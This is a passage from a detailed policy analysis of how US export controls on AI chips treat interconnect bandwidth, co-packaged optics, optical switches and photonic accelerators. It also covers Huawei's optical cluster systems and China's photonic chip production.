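| 548 | 1 billion | 1,096 GB/s |
| 1,000 | 300 million | 600 GB/s |
| 2,048 | 72 million | 293 GB/s |

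These figures assume that all the vectors travel to and from other processors. The 2022 test did not count traffic between an accelerator and its own volatile memory, so if the accelerator kept its data there, only its connection to the host computer counted. A card in a standard server slot exchanges at most about 128 GB/s on recent hardware. Even the smallest array in the table could therefore have stayed outside the 2022 entry, much as the RTX 4090 did.

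An optical input-output chiplet is a small die that converts electrical signals to light and shares a package with other dies. It might carry 2,000 GB/s, more than three times the 2022 limit. But like other optical interconnects, it performs no multiply-accumulate operations, so neither version of 3A090 covers it on its own.

Under the 2022 test, however, adding the chiplet to an H800 would have raised its transfer rate far above 600 GB/s and brought the whole package under the entry.

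A GPU with a TPP of 6,000 that exchanges 500 GB/s over electrical links would have been outside the 2022 entry, but a version with co-packaged optics and a rate of 2,500 GB/s would have been inside it. The current 3A090.a covers both versions.

Adding optical links can now take an accelerator out of the entry. A data-centre GPU with a TPP of 2,000 and an applicable die area of 600 square millimetres has a performance density of 3.3, so 3A090.b covers it. If the optical links require another 50 square millimetres of logic with non-planar transistors, the density falls to 3.1 and neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies. The product with faster links is therefore easier to export, whereas the 2022 rule would have encouraged slower links.

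### Measuring the rate inside a package

The 2022 text counted traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories", but it did not specify whether two dies in the same package were one circuit or two. The connection between an optical die and a controller die in one package is internal wiring if the package is a single integrated circuit, but it is an input and output of both dies if each is a separate circuit.

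For example, the difference could be decisive for the 548 × 548 array in the table if it ran at a billion vectors per second with a host connection of 128 GB/s.

| What the exporter measured | Transfer rate | 2022 result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole package | 128 GB/s | Outside |
| The optical die, with 8-bit signals | 1,096 GB/s | Covered |
| The optical die, with 4-bit signals | 548 GB/s | Outside |
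| The controller die, with 8-bit signals | 1,224 GB/s | Outside, because its score is zero |

Measuring the optical die also raises the problem of bit length again. If the DACs are on the controller die, the signals that cross to the optical die are voltages, which have no rate in bytes until someone decides how many bits each represents. BIS's fixed factor of 8 for analog units applied to the processing score, not the transfer rate.

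The first row was probably correct for a finished package, because the regulations treat multichip integrated circuits as integrated circuits, and a package's natural inputs and outputs are the ones that cross its boundary. An optical die shipped alone would have needed its own measurement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a clearer definition in January 2026, when it required exporters to report "interconnect bandwidth" in some licence applications. It defined the term as the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of a circuit's inputs and outputs, excluding bandwidth to other circuits on the same package. The measure therefore excludes traffic between an optical die and a controller on the same package.

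The same exclusion creates a new difficulty for co-packaged optics. A GPU die may send all its outgoing data to an optical chiplet a few millimetres away, which then sends it out of the package through fibres. If the "circuit" is the GPU die, all this traffic goes to another circuit on the same package, so the reported bandwidth could be close to zero. If the circuit is the whole package, the data leaving through the fibres counts in full. The second reading makes much more sense, since the optics are there to reach other packages. No legal threshold currently depends on the answer, but one might if BIS reused the definition for a new test.

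### Bandwidth returns, mostly as a memory measure

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory. They depend on a memory stack's bandwidth per square millimetre, not on the bandwidth of the processor's links.

Nvidia then reversed the H800's design with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that had much lower arithmetic speed but kept fast links and memory. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold in one part of 3A090.b, and its performance density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold in the other.

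The H20 was much better at generating text than one would expect from its TPP. To generate each token for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights has to read about 70 gigabytes from memory. This takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds at 4,000 GB/s. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds because its memory is slower, even though it has nearly seven times the TPP.

In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain licences for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement covered exports to China and other D:5 countries. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it had 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined.

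On those figures, the H20's memory bandwidth alone was enough to make it subject to the requirement. Its links, including the host connection, carried 1,028 GB/s, slightly less than the separate limit. The government told individual companies about the requirement but did not add it to 3A090, so the maker of an optical accelerator could not have learned of it from the Control List. The government began granting licences for the H20 that August.

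The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to US customers before exporting them to countries of concern. Under its definition, a chip could qualify as advanced on the same three bandwidth figures instead of TPP or performance density. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version in December.

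By contrast, under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews chip exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the main type of volatile memory, and the total includes stacks inside the package and chips outside it. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

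Under the 2026 policy, a chip must be below both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits, and meet the rule's other conditions, to avoid a presumption of denial. A chip with a TPP of 20,000 and a memory bandwidth of 7,000 GB/s faces that presumption, and so does one with a TPP of 22,000 and a memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s. The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it reached both of that entry's limits, so Nvidia needed to bring only one figure below its limit.

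The January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but applicants must report it, and an independent US laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the reported figure.

| Measure | Traffic with memory | Traffic with other chips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate, 2022 | Excluded if volatile | Counted | Control at 600 GB/s, with a score of 4,800 |
| April 2025 requirement | Counted | Counted | Licence if either measure or their sum is high enough |
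| Total DRAM bandwidth, 2026 | Counted | Not counted | Below 6,500 GB/s for case-by-case review |
| Interconnect bandwidth, 2026 | Only memory reached over the interconnect | Counted | Reported and tested, with no limit |

The last two measures overlap when a chip uses optical links to reach memory elsewhere in a data centre. Under the January definitions, this traffic counts as DRAM bandwidth unless the exporter has included it in the interconnect figure. A chip with 6,000 GB/s of local memory bandwidth and another 1,000 GB/s over optical links would therefore pass only if the exporter reported the 1,000 GB/s as interconnect bandwidth.

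The DRAM limit would rarely constrain an optical accelerator that reuses its weights. The 2,048 × 2,048 array from the earlier table needs 293 GB/s for its vectors at a TPP of about 4,800. Loading a new block of weights after every 1,000 vectors adds about 300 GB/s. The total is less than a tenth of the limit.

Other conditions would be harder to meet. BIS described the policy as covering chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, which excludes later products. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of shipments to US customers, measured by total TPP, so a company with few US sales could export very little.

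The November 2026 rule probably did not bring back a bandwidth test for chips, because Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes does not mention one. The rule's threshold for remote access uses TPP alone. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, but the summary gives no minimum speed for the links between them.

### Whether to restore an interconnect test

The best reason to restore a test is that TPP describes one chip at a time, while companies train large models on many. Soon after BIS removed the old condition, Thea Kendler, then its assistant secretary for export administration, explained in a briefing on 6 November 2023 that buyers could achieve the capabilities that worried BIS by networking many chips. She asked companies for technical ways to place hard limits on the number of chips in a network, according to the trade newsletter WTTL's report, *Thea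 Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*.

The performance density criterion covers part of this problem, but probably not for optical packages made entirely with planar transistors. Four such packages with a TPP of 4,700 each would have a combined TPP of 18,800, more than an H200's, yet 3A090 would probably not cover any of them. How closely they could match an H200 in practice would depend largely on their links, whose bandwidth is no longer a criterion in 3A090.

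An interconnect test would also be fairly easy to apply. Manufacturers publish link speeds, and the January rule already requires laboratories to check them.

The experience of 2022 is a strong argument against restoring the test in its old form. If a chip needs a licence only when it exceeds both limits, its maker can avoid the requirement by reducing link speed and keeping all of the chip's computing power. A lower limit on link speed would force a larger reduction, but software can compensate for part of the loss, as DeepSeek found. Many uses of a trained model also need only one chip or a few, so slow links between large groups of chips would barely affect them.

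A bandwidth limit of 1,100 GB/s with no minimum TPP could cover too much, including network switches and optical chiplets that compute nothing. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter that it had not intended the chip controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or to components designed for it.

Any fixed limit would also quickly become outdated. Nvidia's NVLink bandwidth rose from 600 GB/s on the A100 to 900 GB/s on the H100 and 1,800 GB/s on the next generation, and optical links are likely to continue the trend. A limit that covers only the fastest processors today might cover ordinary server chips within a few years.

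A more defensible test would add a third way for a chip to fall under 3A090, alongside high TPP and high density. It might cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and an interconnect bandwidth above some limit. Reducing the link speed would not exempt a chip with a TPP of 4,800, and an optical chiplet would stay outside 3A090 because its TPP is zero. The test could cover the H20, as well as planar optical packages if BIS counted their optical operations. BIS would have to measure bandwidth where data leaves the package, so that co-packaged optics could not make a chip's bandwidth appear lower than it is.

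## How the rules treat optical interconnect products

3A090 and 4A090 do not cover an optical link sold on its own, however much data it carries. Other entries on the Commerce Control List do cover optical links, but most impose only minor requirements on the hardware. A mesh of interferometers is the hardest product to classify because the same chip can route data or multiply a matrix.

### Five kinds of product

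A pluggable transceiver is a module about as long as a finger that slides into a socket on the front of a switch or network card. The switch chip sends electrical signals across the circuit board to the module, where a signal-processing chip cleans them up and a modulator imprints them on laser light. A photodetector converts incoming light back into electrical signals, which pass through the signal-processing chip to the switch chip. An 800-gigabit module typically has eight lanes, each sending about 50 billion symbols per second. Each symbol is one of four brightness levels, so it carries two bits.

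Sending electrical signals across the circuit board wastes power. Nvidia puts the loss at up to 22 decibels for the fastest lanes, which leaves less than 1% of the signal's power. Co-packaged optics shorten the electrical path to a few centimetres or less by moving the modulators and detectors into the switch chip's package. Nvidia puts the loss at 4 decibels for this arrangement, which leaves about 40% of the power. The laser often stays outside the package, where it runs cooler and a technician can replace it.

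Optical input-output chiplets do the same job next to a processor instead of a switch chip. Ayar Labs, a US startup, uses microrings to modulate up to 16 wavelengths, which share a fibre. A photonic interposer, such as Lightmatter's Passage M1000, sits under several dies. A die can send data into it from anywhere on its surface, whereas an ordinary chip has to route its fast connections to the edge.

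Optical circuit switches never convert the light to electricity. In Google's design, two tiny movable mirrors reflect a beam from one fibre into another. The switch has 136 ports and draws at most 108 watts. It doesn't read addresses or store packets, and once the mirrors are set, each connection stays open until the operator changes it. Google used 48 of these switches to connect the 4,096 chips of its TPU v4 supercomputer.

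| Product | Bandwidth given by the maker | The same figure in GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 800-gigabit pluggable transceiver | 0.8 Tb/s each way | 100 |
| Ayar Labs TeraPHY chiplet (2025) | 8 Tb/s, both directions together | 1,000 |
| Celestial AI chiplet, as described by Marvell | 16 Tb/s | 2,000 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 "Davisson" switch | 102.4 Tb/s each way | 12,800 |
| Lightmatter Passage M1000 interposer | 114 Tb/s in total | 14,250 |
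| Nvidia Quantum-X Photonics switch | 115.2 Tb/s each way | 14,400 |

Marvell, a US chip designer, agreed to buy Celestial AI in December 2025.

Makers want to replace pluggable modules because, by their own figures, co-packaged optics use less energy. Nvidia lists 30 watts for a 1.6-terabit pluggable transceiver and 9 watts for the same capacity in co-packaged form, or about 19 and 5.6 picojoules per bit. Broadcom gave 5.5 watts per 800-gigabit port for an earlier co-packaged switch, or 6.9 picojoules per bit, and Ayar Labs has claimed less than 5 picojoules per bit for its chiplet. These companies don't all count the same parts of the link, so the gap between pluggable and co-packaged optics is better established than any ranking among the makers. At Nvidia's figures, the optics for a 102.4-terabit switch would draw 1,920 watts as pluggable modules and 576 watts in co-packaged form.

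### Why a link has no TPP, and one complication

The lasers, modulators and detectors in an optical link perform no MACs, so their TPP is zero at any data rate.

The electronics around them are less simple. At high speed, each symbol smears into its neighbours, and the receiver corrects this with a digital filter that adds up weighted copies of nearby samples. Each weight requires one MAC per symbol. With 20 weights, an 800-gigabit module performs 8 lanes × 50 billion symbols per second × 20, or 8 trillion MACs per second, on incoming data. With 7-bit samples, that is a TPP of 112.

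A large switch chip has far more lanes. Tomahawk 6 has 512, each running at about 100 billion symbols per second. If each had the same kind of filter, the chip would perform 1,024 trillion MACs per second and have a TPP of about 14,300, close to that of Nvidia's H200. The filters are digital, so the argument for keeping an optical engine out of 3A090 would not apply to the switch chip.

A switch chip for AI clusters falls outside 3A090 because of BIS's position on telecommunications equipment. The chip is certainly designed for data centres. Its filters are permanently wired to the data lanes, so no buyer could train a model on them, but 3A090 has no exemption for chips that can't be used for training.

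### Telecommunications equipment

In 2023 a commenter asked how to classify a router or switch component that met the 3A090 parameters but would otherwise belong in Category 5, which covers telecommunications and encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not intended the October 2022 controls to apply to telecommunications equipment, or to parts and components designed for it. It would not classify a router or switch as a computer, so 4A090 would not cover a switch even if it met that entry's parameters.

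The reply is in the explanation printed before the regulation, and 3A090 itself contains no exemption for telecommunications. However, the structure of the rule supports the reply. BIS added .z paragraphs to nine entries to catch powerful chips classified elsewhere. None of those entries is in the telecommunications part of Category 5, so no .z paragraph applies to an ordinary network switch.

Encryption can change the result. BIS warned in the same reply that the encryption part of Category 5 could capture some routers and switches, and the encryption entries have .z paragraphs. For a switch chip that encrypts traffic, it would then matter a great deal whether the MACs in its filters count. It makes sense not to count them, but the exporter would have to rely on BIS's stated intention, because the formula includes every processing unit on the chip.

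In a separate answer about appliances, BIS told exporters to classify a system without regard to whether it contains a 3A090 chip. Taken literally, this would let a company put a powerful AI processor inside a real network switch and keep the switch out of 4A090. The company would still need a licence to ship the processor alone, wherever 3A090 requires one. BIS would presumably object if the processor did much more than manage the network.

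### The entries that cover links

Entry 3A991.p.2 covers otherwise unlisted integrated circuits with a transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more, measured the same way as in the old 600 GB/s test but with no processing condition. Every chiplet in the table exceeds this threshold several times over. Like the processing-speed test in 3A991.p.1, the entry carries only the light anti-terrorism control, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's table *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

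When a chip relays data, the same data counts once as input and again as output. The signal-processing chip in a 400-gigabit transceiver receives 50 GB/s from the switch and sends it on to the fibre, and does the same in the other direction. The text requires counting all inputs and outputs, which gives 200 GB/s and puts the chip over the limit. Counting only the fibre side would give 100 GB/s, which is below the limit. An 800-gigabit module's chip exceeds the limit even if only the fibre side is counted.

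Only entry 4A003.g restricts this hardware more seriously. It covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls this equipment for national security under NS Column 2 of its *Commerce Country Chart*, which matches reasons for control with countries. That column includes China but leaves out most US allies. Licence exception GBS allows many of the remaining shipments without a licence, but not those to China.

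An 800-gigabit transceiver carries 50 times the limit of 2 GB/s, so speed no longer separates one product from another. The result depends on the designer's purpose and on a note that excludes several kinds of equipment:

- internal connections, such as backplanes and buses
- passive interconnection equipment
- "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers"

A standard Ethernet transceiver works equally well in an office network, a telephone exchange or an AI cluster, so it is hard to call it specially designed for combining computers. An older text of the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Supplement No. 1 to Part 774 Category 5* (2012), defines a communication channel controller as a physical interface that controls the flow of digital information and can fit into computer or telecommunications equipment. That definition fits a network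 card well but a transceiver less well, because a transceiver converts the signal without controlling when it is sent.

Nvidia's NVLink switches are more likely to be controlled, since their purpose is to make many processors work as one. Inside a single rack, an exporter can argue that the links are internal, like a backplane. That argument is weaker if optics carry the same links to a second rack. It is strongest for a photonic interposer, because its connections never leave the package. A mirror switch's light path is passive in that it neither amplifies nor regenerates the signal, but motors and electronics move the mirrors. BIS could reasonably read "passive" as referring to cables and connectors.

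Equipment that fails the 4A003.g test may still fall under 4A994.j, which covers external connections between computers that run faster than 80 megabytes per second. 4A994.j has the same exclusions as 4A003.g and carries only the light anti-terrorism control.

Most transceivers probably belong under 5A991, the entry for less sensitive telecommunications equipment. The 2012 text covers transmission equipment that uses a laser with a wavelength above 1,000 nanometres, sends several wavelengths through one fibre, or detects light coherently. Many data-centre transceivers meet the wavelength test because they work at about 1,310 nanometres. Short-range modules at 850 nanometres do not, but another paragraph covers digital equipment that runs faster than 45 megabits per second, as almost all of it now does. The control is again for anti-terrorism reasons only. *Critical-industry goods and critical-industry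 technology* (2024), a UK sanctions schedule, still repeats the paragraphs on lasers.

The United States controls optical interconnect technology much more strictly than the hardware. Entry 5E001.c.3 covers technology for developing or producing telecommunications equipment that switches signals in optical form in less than 1 millisecond. A neighbouring paragraph covers technology for laser equipment that packs wavelengths less than 100 gigahertz apart. It does not cover the common transceivers whose wavelengths are 20 nanometres apart, since that spacing is about 3,500 gigahertz at 1,310 nanometres. Both paragraphs carry the NS Column 1 control, which applies to every country except Canada, although an exception for technology under restriction (TSR) covers many friendly destinations.

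| Entry | What it covers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3A991.p.2 | Chips that exchange 150 GB/s or more | Anti-terrorism only |
| 4A003.g | Equipment for combining computers, above 2 GB/s per link | National security, includes China |
| 4A994.j | External computer links above 80 MB/s | Anti-terrorism only |
| 5A991 | Most optical transmission equipment | Anti-terrorism only |
| 5E001.c.3 | Know-how for optical switching under 1 millisecond | National security, all countries except Canada |

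This wording very probably still applied in December 2026. Morrison Foerster mentioned no change to an interconnect entry among the November amendments, which targeted processors, their designers and the data centres that use them.

Three of the entries impose the same lenient control, but the choice among them can matter. The separate control on Chinese supercomputers, as BIS wrote it in 2022, applied to chips under 3A991 and equipment under 4A003 and 4A994, but did not list 5A991. A transceiver maker could therefore be better off with a telecommunications classification. A note in Category 5 supports that classification for components specially designed for telecommunications equipment.

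One commenter on the supercomputer control asked BIS to exempt networking equipment for a supercomputer maker's offices. BIS agreed that equipment not used in developing, producing or operating a supercomputer was out of scope, but left the exporter to check whether the equipment would be used in those ways. Links between a supercomputer's own processors are plainly used in operating it.

### A GPU with optics in its package

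Adding co-packaged optics to a GPU does not change its TPP, so an H200-class package stays under 3A090.a and a server that contains it stays under 4A090. One commenter asked BIS to exclude computers with only one 3A090 chip. BIS refused because buyers could then get around the chip control by importing finished computers.

A GPU below the 3A090 thresholds stays below them when it gains optical links, unless the links come with circuits that also perform MACs. The package would normally be a 3A991.p item, as the GPU probably already was because of its computing speed.

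The optical parts are not classified with the GPU when they ship separately. The heading of 4A090 mentions "related equipment" and "components", but the paragraph below it covers only items containing a chip that reaches the 3A090.a limit. An optical engine contains no such chip, even if it is designed for one particular AI processor. A company could therefore send the engine to a packaging plant in China without a licence under 4A090, but it would need a licence to send the processor the engine fits.

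The rules treat know-how the same way. Entry 4E001 controls technology "required" for a computer to reach or exceed the 3A090 parameters, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said that even a step as simple as inserting a card could qualify. Instructions for attaching optical links would not qualify, because link speed has not been one of those parameters since 2023.

### A switch that can multiply

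A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by one rearranges a vector without changing its entries:

```
| 0  1  0 |   | 5 |   | 7 |
| 0  0  1 | × | 7 | = | 2 |
| 1  0  0 |   | 2 |   | 5 |
```

A switch does the same thing to streams of data. The signal on input 2 leaves by output 1, the signal on input 3 by output 2, and the signal on input 1 by output 3. The usual count for matrix-vector multiplication gives nine MACs here, though six of them multiply by zero.

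Applied literally to a switch, that method produces high TPP figures. A switch with 64 ports, each carrying 50 billion symbols per second, would count as performing 4,096 × 50 billion, or 205 trillion, MACs per second. At two bits per symbol, its TPP would be 819. Google's 136-port mirror-based switch would have a TPP of about 3,700 at the same symbol rate, or 14,800 if each fibre carries four wavelengths, which is in the same range as an H200.

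The mirror switch should count as performing zero MACs. The definition of a MAC requires an addition, and the switch adds nothing because each output receives light from exactly one input. The rule that ignores speed gains from skipping zeros doesn't change this, because it exists for chips that can also multiply by a full matrix. The mirrors can't do that, since they have no setting that divides one beam among several outputs. The switch also has no theoretical peak to calculate, because a mirror reflects whatever symbol rate the transceivers at each end use.

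A mesh of interferometers is different because it can work as either a switch or a matrix multiplier. In the formula given earlier for a single interferometer, setting θ to zero makes the cosine 1 and the sine 0, so the two beams swap places. Setting θ to 180 degrees sends them straight through. At 90 degrees, each output is a mixture of the two inputs, so inputs of 5 and 7 become about 8.5 and −1.4. The mesh is a switch when every interferometer is set to zero or 180 degrees. At the settings in between, it multiplies by a matrix with many non-zero entries.

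This is possible commercially as well as in theory. The Spanish company iPronics first offered a general-purpose photonic processor based on a programmable mesh, and later an optical circuit switch for data centres.

Sometimes a product's design shows whether it is a switch or a multiplier. A common switch layout, the Beneš network, can connect 64 inputs to 64 outputs in any order with 352 interferometers. Multiplying by any 64 × 64 unitary matrix takes a mesh of 2,016, and multiplying by any 64 × 64 matrix at all takes 4,096. The Beneš network therefore has too few settings to represent a typical weight matrix. A maker who builds only the switch layout, with drivers that offer two positions per interferometer, has a strong case that its product is not a multiplier.

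Marketing is a weaker guide, because a company could sell a full multiplier as a "switch" and let customers discover the other settings. BIS does already use marketing in the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres, and the notes base the processing rate on the highest figure that the manufacturer claims. Advertising matrix multiplication should count against the exporter, but leaving it out of a brochure should prove little.

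Programmability fits the phrase "theoretical peak" most closely, but it covers too much if it includes anything a skilled buyer could build around the chip. A mesh sold as a switch usually has fibres on both sides. To multiply with it, the buyer would need modulators that encode numbers, detectors that read the mixed outputs accurately, and converters for both. The symbol rate would depend on that equipment.

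The best test would therefore combine design and programmability. A product's MACs should count if, as shipped, it can hold intermediate settings, accept input vectors and measure the resulting sums, even when the customer uses it only as a switch. A bare mesh with fibres would not meet this test, and 3A090 would probably exclude it anyway because it lacks a digital processing unit.

Without such a test, a switch's classification could depend on the type of transistor in the digital controller packaged with it. Suppose a switch's 64-port mesh holds each setting with 8 bits. TPP uses the bit length of the longer input, so at 50 billion symbols per second it rises from 819 to 3,277. If the controller has non-planar transistors and covers less than about 550 square millimetres, the performance density exceeds 5.92 and the switch falls under 3A090.a. If the controller is planar, the density is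 undefined and the switch probably falls outside 3A090.a. BIS's statement on telecommunications would help the exporter of the non-planar version, but only if BIS accepted that the mesh was a switch.

However, calling the product a switch could bring its design files under 5E001.c.3. Heaters can change an interferometer in about 10 microseconds, a hundredth of that entry's 1-millisecond limit. The maker would then need a licence or an exception to send the files anywhere except Canada, even though the finished switch might ship to China without either.

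### What links add to weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, released in 2025, shows how much a company can gain by connecting more chips when it cannot buy the best ones. The system joins 384 Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 uses copper cables to join 72 much faster processors in one rack. Electrical signals fade within a few metres at the data rates these links use, so Huawei needed optics to link so many racks.

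The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second, each processor | 780 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per second, whole system | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |

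Each Huawei processor is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the whole Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's system. It also uses 3.9 times the power, so each operation takes about 2.3 times as much energy.

SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 400-gigabit optical transceivers, or 18 per processor. 5,376 of them join the processors inside the system, and the rest connect it to other systems. If each transceiver draws 7 watts, together they use about 48 kilowatts, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the extra power therefore goes to the processors and other electronics rather than the links.

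The optical links allow more of the system's total TPP to be used on a single model, but they don't increase that total. The same 384 processors in 48 separate servers would also have a total TPP of about 4.8 million. A 2025 paper by engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow describes running DeepSeek-R1, a language model that divides much of its work among specialised blocks called experts. Each of 320 dies (two per processor) held one expert, so every token had to travel to several dies and back at each layer that contained experts.

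The engineers reported that each processor generated 1,943 tokens per second in this arrangement, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. That is respectable for a chip of this speed and good evidence that the links work well for running models. It is weaker evidence that they work well for training, where a single slow or broken link can hold up the whole system for weeks.

Huawei announced larger successors in September 2025. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026, is meant to connect 8,192 Ascend 950 processors in 160 cabinets with optical links. Huawei says it will perform 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1.2 quintillion for the Nvidia rack system planned for the same year. Each Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of an H200. The Atlas 960, planned for late 2027, would have 15,488 processors and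 perform 30 quintillion operations per second.

These are plans and peak figures, and combining chips gets harder as their number grows. A system of 8,192 processors has many more parts that can fail than one of 384, and more of its traffic has to pass through several switches. Optical links let Huawei make up for weaker processors by connecting more of them, but it still has to obtain enough processors and memory to fill the cabinets.

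### Who makes the transceivers

Chinese companies dominate the market for finished transceivers. The market research firm LightCounting ranked Innolight, based in Suzhou, as the largest supplier for 2023, and seven of the firm's top ten were Chinese, including Huawei. Innolight and its rival Eoptolink sell mainly to foreign customers, including the large American AI companies, and supply some of those orders from factories in Thailand.

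A US export control on finished transceivers would have little effect on China's supply, because the modules mostly go from China to the United States. The United States has more influence over the parts inside them. Marvell and Broadcom design most of the signal-processing chips for fast modules. Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom are major suppliers of the lasers, alongside Japanese companies such as Mitsubishi Electric.

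Even that influence is limited in Huawei's case. According to SemiAnalysis, CloudMatrix 384 uses linear pluggable optics, which are transceivers that omit the signal-processing chip and rely on the filters in the processor or switch chip at each end. These links have to be shorter and more carefully tuned, but they avoid the component in which American companies are strongest. Chinese companies also make their own lasers, though they have had more trouble producing the fastest ones in volume.

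Huawei has been on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted companies, since 2019, so any item subject to the US regulations needs a licence to go to Huawei, whatever its classification. Since 2020 this has included many foreign-made items that rely on US technology. Moving transceiver chips from 5A991 to a stricter entry would therefore change little for Huawei. It would mainly affect Chinese cloud companies and module makers that are not on the list, and some of those module makers supply American data centres.

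Tighter controls would also give Chinese buyers another reason to replace American parts. A commenter made this argument in 2022 about foreign-made items of low sensitivity, and asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to limit its rules for such items to products that already needed a licence for China. BIS declined, saying that some lower-level items still mattered for national security. China could also retaliate against controls on optical parts by slowing production at American and Japanese laser makers. It has required export licences for indium phosphide, the material used in many transceiver lasers, since February 2025.

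## Whether photonic computing weakens the chip controls

Some Chinese economists expect photonic computing to help China get around US chip controls, and some American analysts take the possibility seriously. The argument has four steps:

1. Photonic accelerators can match controlled chips on important AI work.
2. Chinese companies can make them without the advanced lithography machines that they cannot import. These machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.
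3. ECCN 3A090 does not cover photonic accelerators.
4. The chip controls therefore lose force.

Steps 2 and 3 describe separate ways photonic computing could weaken the controls. If China can build good optical accelerators itself, it hardly matters whether 3A090 covers American ones. If 3A090 does not cover American optical accelerators, Chinese companies could import them even if no Chinese factory could make them. Both possibilities depend on step 1, which has the weakest support.

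### Speed claims and results on AI models

The most impressive figures for Chinese photonic chips come from narrow tasks. The ACCEL chip reportedly ran 3,000 times faster than a leading GPU on certain vision tasks and used 4 million times less energy, according to Matthew Reynolds's CSIS analysis *Controlling Light*. Tsinghua University's Taichi II can reportedly train AI models using only light, with about 1,000 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100. The trade publication All About Industries called the efficiency figure difficult to verify.

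Such figures are poor evidence about large language models, which need many different matrices rather than one fixed image task.

Companies in Europe have more relevant results. Lumai's server runs Llama models with up to 70 billion weights, and Q.ANT has replaced one attention layer of a language model with its photonic chip. Optics can therefore do some of the computation in a real language model. It is unknown whether optics do this better than an export-controlled GPU, since independent tests of Lumai's servers have yet to be done.

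Lightelligence is at an earlier stage with language models. Its current card, PACE 2, handles computer vision and Ising problems, while PACE 3 is meant to run large models. By August 2026 the photonic die for PACE 3 had come back from the factory, but the company had yet to test the complete system, according to Shanghai Xizhi Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published under Lightelligence's legal name. The company planned to give customers engineering samples in the first half of 2027, according to its prospectus, *全球發售* (2026). A compact machine based on PACE 2 runs the access-control system that hundreds of employees use at Lightelligence's offices.

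The gap in raw throughput is also large. If PACE 2's 128 × 128 array runs at 1 gigahertz with 8-bit inputs, its TPP is about 262, and matching one H200 would take 60 cards. Lightmatter's 2025 processor has a TPP of 1,048 as usually calculated, so matching an H200 would take 15 of them.

Training is harder for optics than running a finished model. For each layer, it takes three matrix multiplications of about the same size. Suppose X holds a batch of inputs, W the layer's weights, and G the error signals that come back from the next layer:

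```
Output of the layer:              Y = X W
Error for the layer before it:    E = G Wᵀ
Correction to the weights:        D = Xᵀ G
```

The raised T means that rows and columns swap places. The first two multiplications use the weights, which stay the same for the whole batch. The third multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with each batch. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, and a batch of a million tokens, the array can multiply a million vectors by one block of weights before loading another block. In the third multiplication, it can multiply only 8,192 vectors by each block.

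At 1 gigahertz, the array processes those 8,192 vectors in 8.2 microseconds. If its heaters need 10 microseconds to settle after each change, the array would be idle more than half the time. Designs that supply both factors as light avoid this delay, but they have to convert both from electronic form.

Training also needs finer precision because it changes each weight by tiny amounts. A correction of 0.0001 is far smaller than one 8-bit step, so it is lost to rounding unless the electronics keep a more precise copy of the weights. The reports about Taichi II contain no evidence that it has solved these problems at the scale of a large language model.

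The first step of the argument is therefore true for some optimisation and vision tasks. It is plausible but unproven for running language models, and almost no evidence supports it for training them.

### Photonic production in China

China can probably make capable photonic dies without EUV machines, because these dies gain little from finer manufacturing processes. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reportedly made the ACCEL chip with a decades-old 180-nanometre process.

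Less is known about how many such dies Chinese factories can produce. In March 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said a photonic production line would be ready that year. The line reportedly belonged to the Beijing company Sintone. According to All About Industries, Sintone's head, Sui Jun, pointed out that it needed no EUV machines. CSIS could not establish whether Sintone had finished the line.

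The evidence is better for a pilot line that Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened in Wuxi in 2024. In June 2025 the university announced its first six-inch wafers and series production of high-speed chips. Leading chip factories use 12-inch wafers, which have four times the area, so this is still a modest operation.

China's position in materials and components is uneven. Its manufacturers have about 42% of the world's capacity for thin-film lithium niobate, a material used in fast modulators, according to All About Industries. Their share of the market for particularly fast laser chips is only about 4%.

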